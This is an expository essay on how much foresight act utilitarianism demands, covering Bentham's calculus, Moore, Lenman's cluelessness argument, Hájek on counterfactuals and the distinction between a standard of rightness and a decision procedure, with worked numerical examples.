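# How much foresight act utilitarianism demands, and whether any computer could supply it

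## What act utilitarianism requires an agent to know

Act utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more total welfare, where welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Jeremy Bentham set out its classic form in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. It is the standard example of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes.

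Act utilitarianism can be stated in one sentence, but to apply it strictly, an agent would have to know what each possible act would lead to, for everyone, for as long as the effects last.

### The formula, in two versions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the definition of act utilitarianism into separate claims, most of which add to what an agent must know. The consequences for all people, or all sentient beings, count equally, so the agent must consider effects beyond her own family and country. The total matters, so tiny effects on a great many people can outweigh a large effect on one. The theory also asks for the best act, so an agent who has found a good act does not know that it is right until she has compared it with the others.

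Write V(a) for the value of an act a. Then:

V(a) = Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ(a)

The term wᵢₜ(a) stands for the welfare of individual i at time t if the agent does a. The first sum covers everyone alive at the time of the act or later, and the second covers every moment of each life after the act. Act a is right when V(a) is at least as large as V(b) for every alternative b. The formula does not depend on what the agent knows or could have found out.

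Many utilitarians prefer a version that does. They replace the value of what would in fact happen with expected value, the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability:

EV(a) = Σⱼ P(Oⱼ | a) × V(Oⱼ)

Each Oⱼ is a complete way the world might go after the act, V(Oⱼ) is the total welfare in it, and P(Oⱼ | a) is its probability if the agent does a.

The two versions can disagree sharply. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, borrows a medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Dr Jill can give her patient drug B, which is sure to cure him with some unpleasant side effects (value +75). She also has drugs A and C, one of which would cure him perfectly (+100) and the other kill him (−100), but she cannot tell which is which. Leaving him untreated is worth −50. If acts are judged by their actual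 consequences, she should prescribe whichever of A and C is the cure. If they are judged by expected value, she should prescribe B, because A and C each come to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Dr Jill knows for certain that B is not the best of her options, yet most people would want their own doctor to prescribe it.

In the opposite case, a sensible act turns out badly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills the runaway. Alice acted wrongly if rightness depends on actual consequences, and rightly if it depends on expected consequences. Defenders of the actual-consequences version add that nobody should blame her. The expected-consequences version must also specify whether the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief or those her evidence supports, which she may have misjudged.

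### Five tasks

Whichever version an agent adopts, the work divides into five tasks:

1. List the available acts.
2. Predict what follows from each.
3. Find the welfare of each affected individual.
4. Add over individuals and times.
5. Search for the act with the highest total.

The computer scientist James Gips made much the same division in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991). To reason as a consequentialist, he wrote, a robot needs a way to describe the world, generate possible acts, predict the situation each would lead to, and evaluate that situation. Gips located the ethical part of the machine entirely in the evaluation. The rest is knowledge of how the world works, so most of the burden would remain even if everyone agreed about what makes a life go well.

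Feldman shows that the tasks quickly become too large for a person by removing the simplifications from the Dr Jill example. He found at least 24,000 drugs available by prescription in the United States, and she could prescribe any of them, in any dose and any combination, rather than choose from just four options. There are about 288 million possible pairs alone. She might reasonably consider only the sensible options, but to identify them she must already have some idea of what the others would do, which is the second task again.

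The second task is harder because an outcome here is a whole future for the world, and Dr Jill's evidence leaves open thousands of these for each drug, perhaps infinitely many. For the third task, she needs a number for how well each person fares. Gips asks how anyone could predict well-being "in a way that is additive, or even comparable". A shortage of data is only part of the difficulty. We can learn what Jones and Smith each prefer by watching what they choose, but we can't learn from their choices whether Jones wants his outcome more than Smith wants hers.

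The fourth task is only arithmetic, but there is a lot of it. Gips writes the general form as a weighted sum over persons. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight and so must include every person in the sum. For the fifth task, if Dr Jill has a million alternatives, working out the value of one is only a millionth of the job.

Feldman argues that judging acts by expected value takes more knowledge than judging them by actual consequences, even though it requires only probabilities. An agent judging by actual consequences needs to know the one future that each act would produce, whereas an agent judging by expected value needs to know every future that each act might produce, with a value and a probability for each. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks that this overstates the difficulty. An agent can know which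 of two acts has the higher expected value without knowing the expected value of either, just as a pair of scales can show which of two bags is heavier without giving the weight of either. Greaves is right that the comparison is easier, but it still requires some grounds for thinking that the differences between the two futures favour one act.

### Bentham's calculus

Bentham made the first serious attempt at a procedure in chapter 4 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He took welfare to consist of pleasure and the absence of pain, and he named seven dimensions for measuring pleasures and pains. Four apply to a pleasure or pain by itself: intensity, duration, certainty and propinquity (how soon it comes). Two concern what follows it. Fecundity is the chance that more of the same kind will follow, and purity is the chance that the opposite kind will not.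 The seventh dimension, extent, is the number of people affected.

The agent starts with one of the people whom the act most immediately affects. She estimates the value of each pleasure and pain that the act seems to produce for that person, first the initial ones and then those that come later, and weighs the total pleasure against the total pain. She repeats this for everyone else whose interests the act appears to affect. Finally, she compares the total for those who gain with the total for those who lose.

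Suppose a man on his way home from work stops to help an old lady across the road. Bentham's chapter gives no units and no rule for combining the dimensions, so the values below are invented, and they are combined by multiplying intensity by duration in minutes by certainty.

| Person | Pleasure or pain | Intensity | Minutes | Certainty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old lady | Relief at getting across | 3 | 10 | 0.9 | +27 |
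| Old lady | Embarrassment at needing an arm | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Old lady | Telling her sister about it that evening | 2 | 15 | 0.4 | +12 |
| Old lady | Worry the next time she crosses alone | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | −2 |
| Helper | Satisfaction | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | +8 |
| Helper | Standing in the rain | 1 | 3 | 1.0 | −3 |
| Helper | Missing his bus | 2 | 15 | 0.3 | −9 |

The old lady's balance is +36 and the helper's is −4, so the act has a good tendency of 32 units. The later effects (the evening's conversation, the worry and the missed bus) account for fecundity and purity. Extent is the number of people affected, which is two. Propinquity hardly matters here because everything happens within a few days. The formula for V(a) also leaves it out, since a minute of pleasure adds the same amount to the sum whenever it comes.

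Bentham's calculus includes certainty as one of its dimensions, so he was already working with something close to expected value. The six steps he lists cover little beyond the third and fourth tasks. They determine whether a single act is good or bad on balance, and leave the agent to list the alternatives, repeat the calculation for each and compare the results. They also take the predictions as given. Bentham tells the agent to count what *appears* to follow and the people who *appear* to be concerned, which keeps the calculation short but can leave people out. The table omits the sister, who presumably also had feelings about the story.

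### From two people to a later population

The sister would be easy to add, but Greaves uses the same small act to show that nobody could add some of the others it affects. Because the helper stops, he and the old lady reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time. They delay or hurry many strangers by a few seconds by getting in their way or staying out of it. Those strangers do the same to more strangers, which changes who meets whom by chance. Some of the people involved were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is conceived.

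An identity-affecting effect is one that changes which people are later born. The idea owes most to Derek Parfit, who argued in 1984 that none of us would have existed if our parents had conceived at a somewhat different time. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) point out that a typical ejaculation contains some 200 million sperm, so a difference of a few milliseconds may be enough to change which one fertilizes the egg. They conclude that almost anything a person does can be expected to have identity-affecting effects.

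Rough arithmetic can help us judge whether the effects of a single pause at the kerb reach that far. If people have one child each on average and live for 80 years, or about 29,000 days, then an act that disturbs one day for each of 29,000 people will alter about one conception. An act that does this to 290 people has about a one in a hundred chance of altering one. The helper may well not alter a conception that day. But the people he delayed start the next day slightly differently than they otherwise would have, and they meet others, so the number of disturbed days keeps rising.

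After the first changed conception, the growth no longer depends on traffic. The new child will do things all their life that the other child would not have done, including having children. At two children per person, and ignoring marriages between cousins, one changed child has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, all of whom also disturb other people's days. MacAskill and Mogensen use road deaths as an example. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one new motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. The act also prevents the crashes that the drivers who now never exist would have had. The numbers of deaths caused and prevented both grow over time, and after enough generations there may be nobody alive who would have existed if the helper had walked on.

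In Bentham's table, the same people exist whichever act the agent chooses, and only their pleasures and pains differ. When acts have identity-affecting effects, V(a) and V(b) are sums over two different populations. The third task then requires the agent to know the welfare of people who do not exist yet and, to compare the acts, the welfare of people who never will.

The table's 32 units are also very small compared with the possible effect of changing which child is born, even counting only one child in the first generation. A life of 80 years contains about 28 million waking minutes. If the child who is born is happier than the one who would have been born by an average of a thousandth of a unit of intensity over a lifetime, the gain is 28,000 units. If she is less happy by the same amount, the loss is 28,000 units.

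### Standard and method

No one has ever chosen an act by doing this sum, and Bentham did not expect anyone to. He wrote that his process need not be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", only kept in view, and that the more closely people follow it, the more exact their judgments become. His remark depends on a distinction that later utilitarians made explicit, between the standard that makes an act right and the method a person uses to choose one.

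A criterion of rightness is what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though the golfer doesn't calculate any forces. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. It must consist of steps the agent can take, as Feldman insists, and end in the choice of an act.

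The formula for V(a) is a criterion, and views on the burden it places on agents differ over four questions. The first is whether the formula must also serve as a procedure, so that an agent has to calculate at all. The second is whether distant effects matter to the choice when nobody can foresee them. James Lenman holds that they do, and that our ignorance of them defeats the theory. The third is whether a better reasoner than a human could do the calculation. Nick Bostrom suggests that one could, saying that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, would be far better at it. The fourth is whether some limit holds for every reasoner, however capable.

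## The view that ignorance of distant effects defeats the theory

G. E. Moore accepted the main idea behind act utilitarianism, that our duty is whichever act would produce the most good, although he counted other goods besides welfare. In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he asks what a person would have to know to show that an act is her duty. She would have to know which other conditions will combine with the act, exactly what will result, and every event that the act will affect in any way "throughout an infinite future". She would also have to know how good or bad all of this is, and know as much about every alternative. Nobody knows nearly enough about causes to do this, so Moore concludes that we can never be sure that any act is our duty.

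He counts an act as possible if nothing would have prevented it had the agent thought of it, so she can fail in her duty by overlooking an alternative. He suggests that the most we can hope to do in ethics is compare a few acts that people are likely to consider and determine which of them is best.

Even this modest comparison depends on what Moore calls a "large postulate", that effects too distant to forecast will not generally reverse the balance of good among the effects we can forecast. He says nobody guides a choice by forecasting more than a few centuries ahead, and most people are satisfied with looking years, months or days ahead. Without the postulate, we have no grounds for calling one act even probably better than another. Moore defends it tentatively, arguing that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whichever act we chose,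 and the act's own effects thin out into "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". He thinks that in most cases the choice will not matter in a hundred years. He admits that this needs proof but does not offer any.

### The bandit's mercy

Cluelessness means having no grounds to judge which of two acts has the better total consequences. James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we are in this position with most of what we do. Lenman's best-known example, quoted in Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020), is set in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit named Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so millions of people later die as a result of Richard's mercy.

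Angie need not have been unusual in being an ancestor of Hitler. Shiller points out that Hitler's family tree has something like 2¹⁰⁰ places in her generation, far more than there were people alive to fill them. The same people therefore fill many places each. Most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were ancestors of Hitler, so anyone who saved one of their lives was in Richard's position.

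Killing or sparing a future parent obviously changes who is born, but everyday acts do too, as in Greaves's example of someone helping an old lady. In Shiller's example, a choice of breakfast cereal changes who is born by upsetting a roommate's dinner plans.

### How many later lives differ

We can roughly estimate how far such a change spreads. Suppose an act changes one conception, a generation lasts 25 years, and the world continues to have about 130 million births a year, the figure Shiller uses. Suppose also that each person has two children, with a partner picked at random.

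The low estimate counts only descendants, so the number of changed people doubles in each generation. The high estimate also assumes that each changed person shifts the timing of five other people's days, every day for a lifetime of 29,000 days. Each of those people conceives a child on two of their 29,000 days, so the shifts change about ten more conceptions, and the number of changed people grows twelvefold in each generation.

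| Years after the first changed conception | People in that generation who would not otherwise have existed: low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 12 |
| 250 | About 1,000 (one in three million) | Nearly everyone |
| 2,500 | Everyone | Everyone |

On the low estimate, the change takes nearly 900 years to reach the whole population. By the end of the 2,500 years, between 200 and 300 billion people will have lived who otherwise would not have. People don't pair off at random, oceans and mountains slow the spread, and the birth rate over so long a period is very uncertain. But the low estimate counts only effects that spread through parenthood, and only a very isolated community could remain unaffected for the full 2,500 years.

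This weakens Moore's defence of his postulate, because a change that eventually replaces everybody is not a trifling modification. Moore wrote when little was known about genetics, and Shiller suggests that Moore may not have grasped how changes of identity multiply.

### Lenman's argument in steps

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, sets out the argument as a series of numbered claims. Slightly shortened, they are:

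1. Acts that affect who is born typically have massive effects, which spread through later history in ways that nobody can make out.
2. Many of the most morally significant acts affect who is born, and a great many trivial acts lead to others that do.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a drop in the ocean of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
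5. If consequentialism is true, then, we can hardly ever tell whether our most significant acts are right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust dramatically affected who was born, so if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether he acted wrongly.
7. We can tell that he acted wrongly.
8. Consequentialism is therefore false.

A utilitarian might accept step 5, which implies only that the theory is hard to apply, but steps 6 and 7 make the theory conflict with something we know. The Holocaust killed millions of people who would have had children, and it changed the lives of millions more. A utilitarian who judges by actual consequences must weigh the deaths and suffering against all of later history, which would have contained different people without the Holocaust.

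One way to block step 3 is to count fewer things as consequences. In ordinary speech, we often treat a chain of causes as broken when another person makes a free choice or a coincidence intervenes. On this view, the Holocaust was not a consequence of Richard's mercy, because Hitler chose it. The handout suggests that this response does not fit the spirit of consequentialism. Our reason to relieve a famine seems the same whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it. The formula for V(a) makes no exception for welfare that reaches people through someone else's choice, and a utilitarian would need a reason to add one.

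### A drop in the ocean

Lenman objects to the suggestion that the agent should act on the effects she can foresee. He thinks these effects give a consequentialist only an extremely weak reason to act, because they are such a small part of what is at stake.

Some arithmetic illustrates his point. Suppose an act changes 200 billion lives, and each is typically better or worse than the life it replaces by a tenth of the value of saving a life. If these differences are independent, they partly cancel, but the net difference, for better or worse, is still typically equivalent to saving about 45,000 lives. Saving one life now then raises the chance of having done the better act from 50% to about 50.0009%. Greaves thinks that Lenman's objection to consequentialism fails, but accepts that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact have better consequences than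 another.

Lenman expects the utilitarian to reply that we should choose by expected value, and he raises several objections. If we choose this way because it produces the best results, he argues, we are relying on another claim about total consequences, about which we are just as clueless. An act's distant effects may also have an expected value of zero for two different reasons: we know that they are unimportant, or we know that they are very important but have no idea whether they are good or bad. Lenman thinks it is sophistry to treat these cases alike. Finally, he argues that if visible effects count for less when hidden effects are large, we could have a stronger reason to do a trivial act with no hidden effects than to save a child.

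The MIT handout answers the charge of weakness well by arguing that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Utilitarians who judge acts by expected value can therefore keep saving children, provided that the unseen effects don't favour either act. In *Clues for consequentialists*, Burch-Brown (2014) adds on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. But for someone who judges each act by its actual consequences, the point of saving the child is to make the total value greater, and the probability that it will be greater is only 50.0009%.

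### The consequences of acts that nobody does

Lenman assumes that there is a fact about which act has better consequences, and argues that we can't find out what it is. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is such a fact.

Suppose that you help an old lady across the road when you could have gone to the pub. Read literally, the usual definition of consequentialism makes no sense, because it compares the consequences of the two acts, and an act that nobody performs has no consequences. Only helping the old lady has any, so it trivially has both the best and the worst consequences.

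The definition must therefore mean the consequences that going to the pub *would have had*. Statements about what would have happened if something had been different are called counterfactuals, and Hájek argues that the ones the theory needs are not true. He assumes that some events are matters of real chance. If you had gone to the pub, the next coin someone tossed might or might not have landed heads, and Hájek finds it laughable to insist on either answer. On this assumption, which sperm fertilizes an egg is also a matter of chance, so there is no truth about which child would have been conceived next, let alone about the joys and sorrows of that child's great-grandchildren. Hájek calls such counterfactuals false and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker regards them as indeterminate, but the theory needs them to be true.

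The problem also affects cases that ought to be easy. Suppose a psychopath can flip a fair coin wired to a doomsday device, which will kill billions of people if the coin lands heads. It isn't true that these people would die if he flipped the coin, only that there is a one-half chance they would. Act utilitarians can still object that he would expose them to a risk, but that objection leaves out the badness of the deaths themselves.

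If the world contains no chance, its exact state at one moment fixes everything that follows. But "going to the pub" doesn't specify an exact state. You might have arrived 17 milliseconds after a given second or 18, and for all anyone knows, the two arrivals would lead to different children being born and to histories of very different value. Hájek concludes that even in a world without chance, there is no fact about how good things would have been if you had gone to the pub.

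This half of the objection is easier to answer. Greaves assumes determinism and compares acts described precisely enough that each could lead to only one future. A utilitarian can likewise treat every exact sequence of movements as a separate alternative, but then many of the alternatives will be acts that nobody could choose on purpose.

Whether a perfect predictor could find V(a) for every act depends on whether the world contains chance. In a world without chance, the predictor could take each exactly described act, trace the one future that follows and work out V(a). If there is chance, then on Hájek's view V(a) does not exist for acts left undone, so the predictor could not find it even if it knew every fact. Pruss (2008), in *Consequentialism and counterfactuals*, made the same objection earlier and noted that a follower of Molinism would escape it. Molinism is the doctrine that there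 are truths about what free creatures would have done in situations they never faced, and that God knows them. Without such truths, the predictor could still know the chance of each possible future and so work out EV(a). Judging acts by EV(a) is one of the repairs Hájek considers.

Lenman set chance aside because he thought endlessly branching futures would only make matters worse for consequentialists. Shiller argues that chance makes distant effects fade, much as Moore hoped. Suppose one coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone tosses one of them until it lands against its bias, then switches to the other, and so on. The hundredth toss has a little under a 51% chance of landing the way the first coin was biased, so by then the choice of first coin hardly matters. Similarly, sparing Angie made Hitler himself possible but may hardly have changed the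 chance that someone like him would appear.

Even a very small shift in probability can matter to a utilitarian, since changing the probability of a genocide with ten million victims by one in ten million is worth one life in expectation. Shiller's estimates of how many futures each act leaves open suggest shifts far smaller than that. But the estimates assume that events such as conceptions are a matter of chance under the fundamental laws of nature, which Shiller grants is uncertain. They also cover only routine acts, which don't push history in any lasting direction.

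### Whether a moral theory must guide action

Besides making the argument from Hitler, Lenman complains more generally that consequentialism gives us no usable guidance. This objection counts against the theory only if a true moral theory must be able to guide the people it applies to.

That premise is somewhat plausible. We usually think that people ought to do only what they can. Someone who doesn't know the combination of a safe can physically turn the dial to the right numbers, but it would be odd to say that she ought to open it and acts wrongly when she fails. An instruction to do whatever will have the best consequences until the end of history seems rather similar.

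Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends utilitarianism, replies that Lenman takes the questions in the wrong order, because we have to settle what matters before we can ask whether we can track it. Chappell compares the argument to a bad argument about free will, in which someone who thinks that free will is incompatible with determinism infers that determinism is false because she believes in free will. She may reason in the other direction, and conclude that nobody has free will if she learns that determinism is true. If we can't tell which acts do more good than harm, Chappell says, then we are lost, and it would be wishful thinking to change our view of what matters to avoid that conclusion. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, similarly argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism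 about knowledge troubles people who believe in a mind-independent world.

Lenman advises people who aren't consequentialists to ordinarily disregard the invisible effects of their acts. He allows that these effects matter, but only as earthquakes do, not as a moral concern. In reply, Chappell imagines that the gods give you a box, and you know only that opening it will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. You would have no idea what to do, but you would desperately want to find out, and it would be callous to shrug. Greaves adds that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so ignorance of them is a problem for non-consequentialists too.

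Chappell is convincing about what matters but has shown less about what makes an act right. One can agree that the welfare of distant generations matters enormously and still think, given the example of the safe, that "right" should describe something an agent could aim at. Many utilitarians disagree, and say that the theory sets a standard for right action without supplying a method for deciding what to do.

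His point about guidance doesn't answer step 7 either, which depends on our knowing that Hitler acted wrongly. A utilitarian who judges by actual consequences can say that Hitler was wicked whatever his actions led to, because he meant to kill millions of people. But most of us think his actions were also wrong, and that we know this already, before all their consequences have occurred. To agree, the utilitarian has to judge those actions by the consequences anyone could have expected.

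## The view that the theory sets a standard and not a method

Many utilitarians think Lenman's complaint about guidance rests on a mistake about what the theory is for. Bales (1971) gave their reply its usual modern form in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had rejected the theory because people who try to apply it to real cases run into practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales answered that these critics confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

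This reply doesn't answer the argument about Hitler, which concerns the standard itself. The agent also still needs some other way to choose. Utilitarians usually say that she should use whichever method has the best consequences, and that for people this is rarely calculation.

### Mill's sailors

The idea is much older than Bales. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill (1861) considers the complaint that people don't have time before acting to work out how an act will affect the general happiness. He replies that Christians don't have time to read both Testaments before everything they do, yet nobody concludes that Christianity can't guide conduct. People have had "the whole past duration of the human species" to learn what different kinds of act tend to lead to, so someone tempted to steal doesn't have to work out from scratch whether theft makes people unhappy.

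Mill compares people making moral choices to sailors. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors don't calculate the Nautical Almanac, the published tables of where the sun, moon and stars will be. They go to sea with the calculations already done. In the same way, Mill thinks, people go through life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong. They follow rules, which he calls secondary principles. People can improve these rules, and they need to appeal to the principle of utility itself only when two rules conflict.

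Mill's main example is lying. A lie may get someone out of an awkward moment, but it also weakens people's trust in one another's word, on which most of social life depends. He allows exceptions, chiefly when a person can be saved from great harm only by denying a fact, for example to keep information from a criminal or bad news from someone dangerously ill. He wants people to acknowledge these exceptions and define their limits so that they don't spread.

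### Calculating only when it helps

Henry Sidgwick made the distinction explicit in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), writing that the standard of right action need not be what we consciously aim at. If people produce more happiness when they often act from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians should prefer those motives.

Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, builds on this view by describing a person who lives by it. Subjective consequentialism is the view that an agent facing a choice should always try to determine which act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act should be judged by its actual results, however the agent came to choose it. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living by the objective standard but not to any particular way of making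 decisions.

An act utilitarian will often have reason not to calculate the consequences of her options. An emergency may be over before she finishes, and some choices, such as which shoelace to tie first, aren't worth the effort. Deliberating can also make the outcome worse. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose his nerve, and a tightrope walker who thinks about the value of concentrating may lose concentration and fall.

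Railton goes further with the example of Juan, who normally sees his wife Linda every other week because they work in different places. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip. He could have given the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton supposes that this would have done more good and that Juan knows it. Juan therefore acts wrongly by the objective standard. But if he had the kind of character that would have led him to stay at home, he would have been less devoted to Linda and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, so he might have done less good over his whole life. Sidgwick held that a utilitarian must always condemn knowingly doing anything other than what one believes best for universal happiness. Railton replies that the best character a person can have may include a willingness to knowingly do something other than what would be best.

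R. M. Hare, in *Moral Thinking* (1981), says more about when to calculate. He divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned and feel bad about breaking. At the critical level, they set these principles aside and look for the act, or the set of principles, with the best consequences for everyone affected. A being with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, which Hare calls an archangel, would need only the critical level. Hare thinks the rest of us should use it when our principles conflict, when a case is too unusual for them to fit, and when we decide which principles to hold and teach our children, preferably with time to think and the facts available. Under pressure, he thinks we usually do better to trust our principles, because we then have the least time and are most likely to deceive ourselves.

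Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains that the agent should value honesty for its own sake, and feel guilty at the thought of lying even when she is convinced that a lie would do more good. Eggleston contrasts principles like this with a shopper's tips for finding the tastiest tomato, which she drops as soon as she sees that another tomato is better.

For act utilitarians, the standard is still the total welfare each act produces. Rule utilitarians disagree, and say that an act is right if the system of rules that would be best if generally accepted permits it. Railton objects that following such rules could be disastrous when other people don't accept them. Both sides can agree with Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, that consequentialists should prescribe making decisions mainly by rules.

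### An example with numbers

Suppose Ruth makes 200 promises during her life that later become inconvenient. For 180 of them, keeping the promise would produce 10 more units of welfare than breaking it. For the other 20, breaking it would produce 10 more units than keeping it. Each time, calculating which kind of promise she faces takes an hour, which she could have used to produce 1 unit of welfare.

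If she is impartial, her calculations are wrong 5% of the time. But breaking a promise always suits her, so she may decide to break one whenever she is unsure. In that case, suppose she breaks 15% of the promises she ought to keep and never keeps one she ought to break. Suppose also that 8 of the 20 exceptions are emergencies she could recognise at a glance, such as a neighbour needing a lift to hospital.

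| How Ruth decides | Wrongly broken | Wrongly kept | Loss from mistakes | Cost of calculating | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every promise | 0 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Keeps every promise except in obvious emergencies | 0 | 12 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Calculates impartially | 9 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Calculates with a bias towards herself | 27 | 0 | 270 | 200 | 470 |

Ruth acts wrongly twice as often by keeping every promise as she would by calculating impartially. She still does better overall, because calculating would lose 200 units and prevent only 100 units' worth of mistakes.

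More generally, let p be the share of cases in which the rule gives the wrong answer, e the share in which calculation does, s the amount at stake and c the cost of calculating. Following the rule loses p × s per decision, and calculating loses e × s + c. Calculation is therefore better only when

e + c/s < p

For Ruth without bias, the left side is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.1.

The formula assumes that the same amount is at stake each time. Railton notes that when the stakes vary, how often someone acts rightly doesn't settle which method is better. If each of the 20 exceptions were worth 50 units, keeping every promise would lose 1,000 units, while impartial calculation would lose 340 and biased calculation 470. This is a good reason for Hare's agent to move to the critical level in unusual, high-stakes cases.

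The table leaves out how other people would respond to Ruth's calculating. Eggleston reports the objection that if everyone calculated, nobody could count on anyone else to stick to a plan. Sunstein (2023) observes in *Second-Order Decisions* that people and institutions that know they may err often adopt rules or presumptions, which make deciding easier and mistakes less likely.

### Deciding how long to decide

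Deliberating is itself an act with consequences, so a utilitarian can ask how much of it would be best. Before Ruth thinks about a promise, she would have to decide how long to think about it. Before that, she would have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on. If each of these decisions uses up 1 unit, ten of them use up everything at stake in the promise before she has begun to think about the promise itself.

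Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the regress as a series of growing decision problems. In the first, someone chooses how much to save for retirement. The second adds the methods she might use to choose an amount, and the third adds ways of choosing a method. The reason for each step seems to apply equally to the next. Yet Lin points out in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that everyone stops somewhere in daily life, so we need to explain why stopping is rational.

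Some theorists try to prove that the problems in the series eventually converge on a single limit, or that beyond a certain level they all lead to the same act. Thorstad doubts that the enormous problems high in the series have much to do with the ones people face. Jon Elster suggests instead that the agent should stop at some level and settle for a good enough option. Thorstad objects that nothing guarantees that acting without further thought will turn out well enough, and that deciding what counts as good enough can itself take deliberation.

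Railton's solution is more practical. People can develop standing dispositions to spend more or less time on a decision, depending on how important it seems, how much information they have and how predictable the result is. Ruth gives a small promise ten seconds' thought out of habit, without first deciding how long to spend on it.

The distinction between standard and method explains why Ruth may rely on this habit. Thorstad argues that we should judge separately whether an act, a way of deliberating, and a way of choosing how to deliberate are each the best available. On this view, stopping after ten seconds can be right because nothing else would have done more good, even if Ruth didn't work that out first. The regress defeats only the view that every act, including every act of deliberation, must follow from a calculation, and Bales and Railton don't hold that view. None of this shows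 that Ruth's habits are good ones, and she may never have examined them.

In *Deciding How to Decide* (1991), Holly Smith asked whether the regress is a real problem. Her later book, *Making Morality Work* (2018), is about how people with limited knowledge can use a moral theory. It begins with what she calls the Usability Demand, the requirement that every agent be able to use an acceptable moral theory whenever she has a decision to make. An "austere" response rejects the demand and attributes failures to use the theory to the agent, much as Bales does. A "pragmatic" response changes the standard to one that people can use. A "hybrid" response keeps the standard and adds guides for making decisions. Smith thinks the austere response handles false beliefs best, but for agents who are uncertain she proposes many guides, ranked from best to worst. In simple cases, the agent should follow the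 highest-ranked guide she can use.

One of Smith's examples of a guide is "Do what is most likely to be objectively right." If Dr Jill, in Frank Jackson's example, used it, she would have to risk her patient's life by prescribing drug A or drug C. If she used another, "Do what will maximize expected value," she would prescribe the safer drug B, so that guide ought to rank higher. A third, "Do what your predecessor in office did in similar circumstances," requires hardly any thought, so the regress can conveniently end there. But an agent who is unsure of the ranking must also decide how to rank the guides, and at some point she has to rely on a ranking she already accepts.

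### Knowing which rules are best

Mill's comparison with sailors has a weakness. Astronomers calculate the almanac from a theory, and anyone can check their predictions against the sky. Moral rules come from experience, which covers only the effects that people lived to see and could trace to their causes. Nobody has ever observed the total consequences of keeping a promise. Eggleston notes that knowing the tendencies of acts isn't enough, because every effect counts under act utilitarianism, however unusual or delayed. If the best rules are those with the best total consequences, an agent seems to need the same unavailable knowledge to choose rules as to choose acts.

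Railton says it is an empirical question, though not an easy one, which methods to use and when. Mill admits that people still have much to learn about the effects of actions. Neither explains how anyone could learn about effects centuries away.

A stronger reply is that rules can operate on a larger scale than acts. By the earlier estimate, the unseen effects of saving one life typically have a net effect equivalent to saving or losing about 45,000 lives. When a whole society adopts a rule, its visible benefits add up over millions of acts, but the net unseen effect stays about the same size, because it still comes from replacing one later population with another. On these assumptions, a rule that visibly saves 100,000 lives has about a 99% chance of producing better total consequences than going without it. People could therefore know that a rule against murder does good without knowing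 that any single act of restraint does.

The calculation still assumes that the differences between individual lives are independent. A rule that sped up population growth or technological progress could push every later generation in the same direction, and past experience might not show whether that would be good. Ruth is also not choosing for a whole society. If a lifetime of keeping promises does as much visible good as saving one life, the chance that it has better total consequences than the alternative is only 50.0009%, the same as for a single rescue.

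Ruth can instead choose the rules with the highest expected value, based on the effects she can foresee. But she then has to assume that the effects she can't foresee don't favour one rule over another. The distinction between standard and method gives her no reason to assume this.

### A theory that nobody should use

Bernard Williams thought that consequentialism had a serious problem if people had to stop using it to make decisions in large areas of life. If the best results came from nobody ever thinking about total welfare, it is hard to see what purpose the theory would serve.

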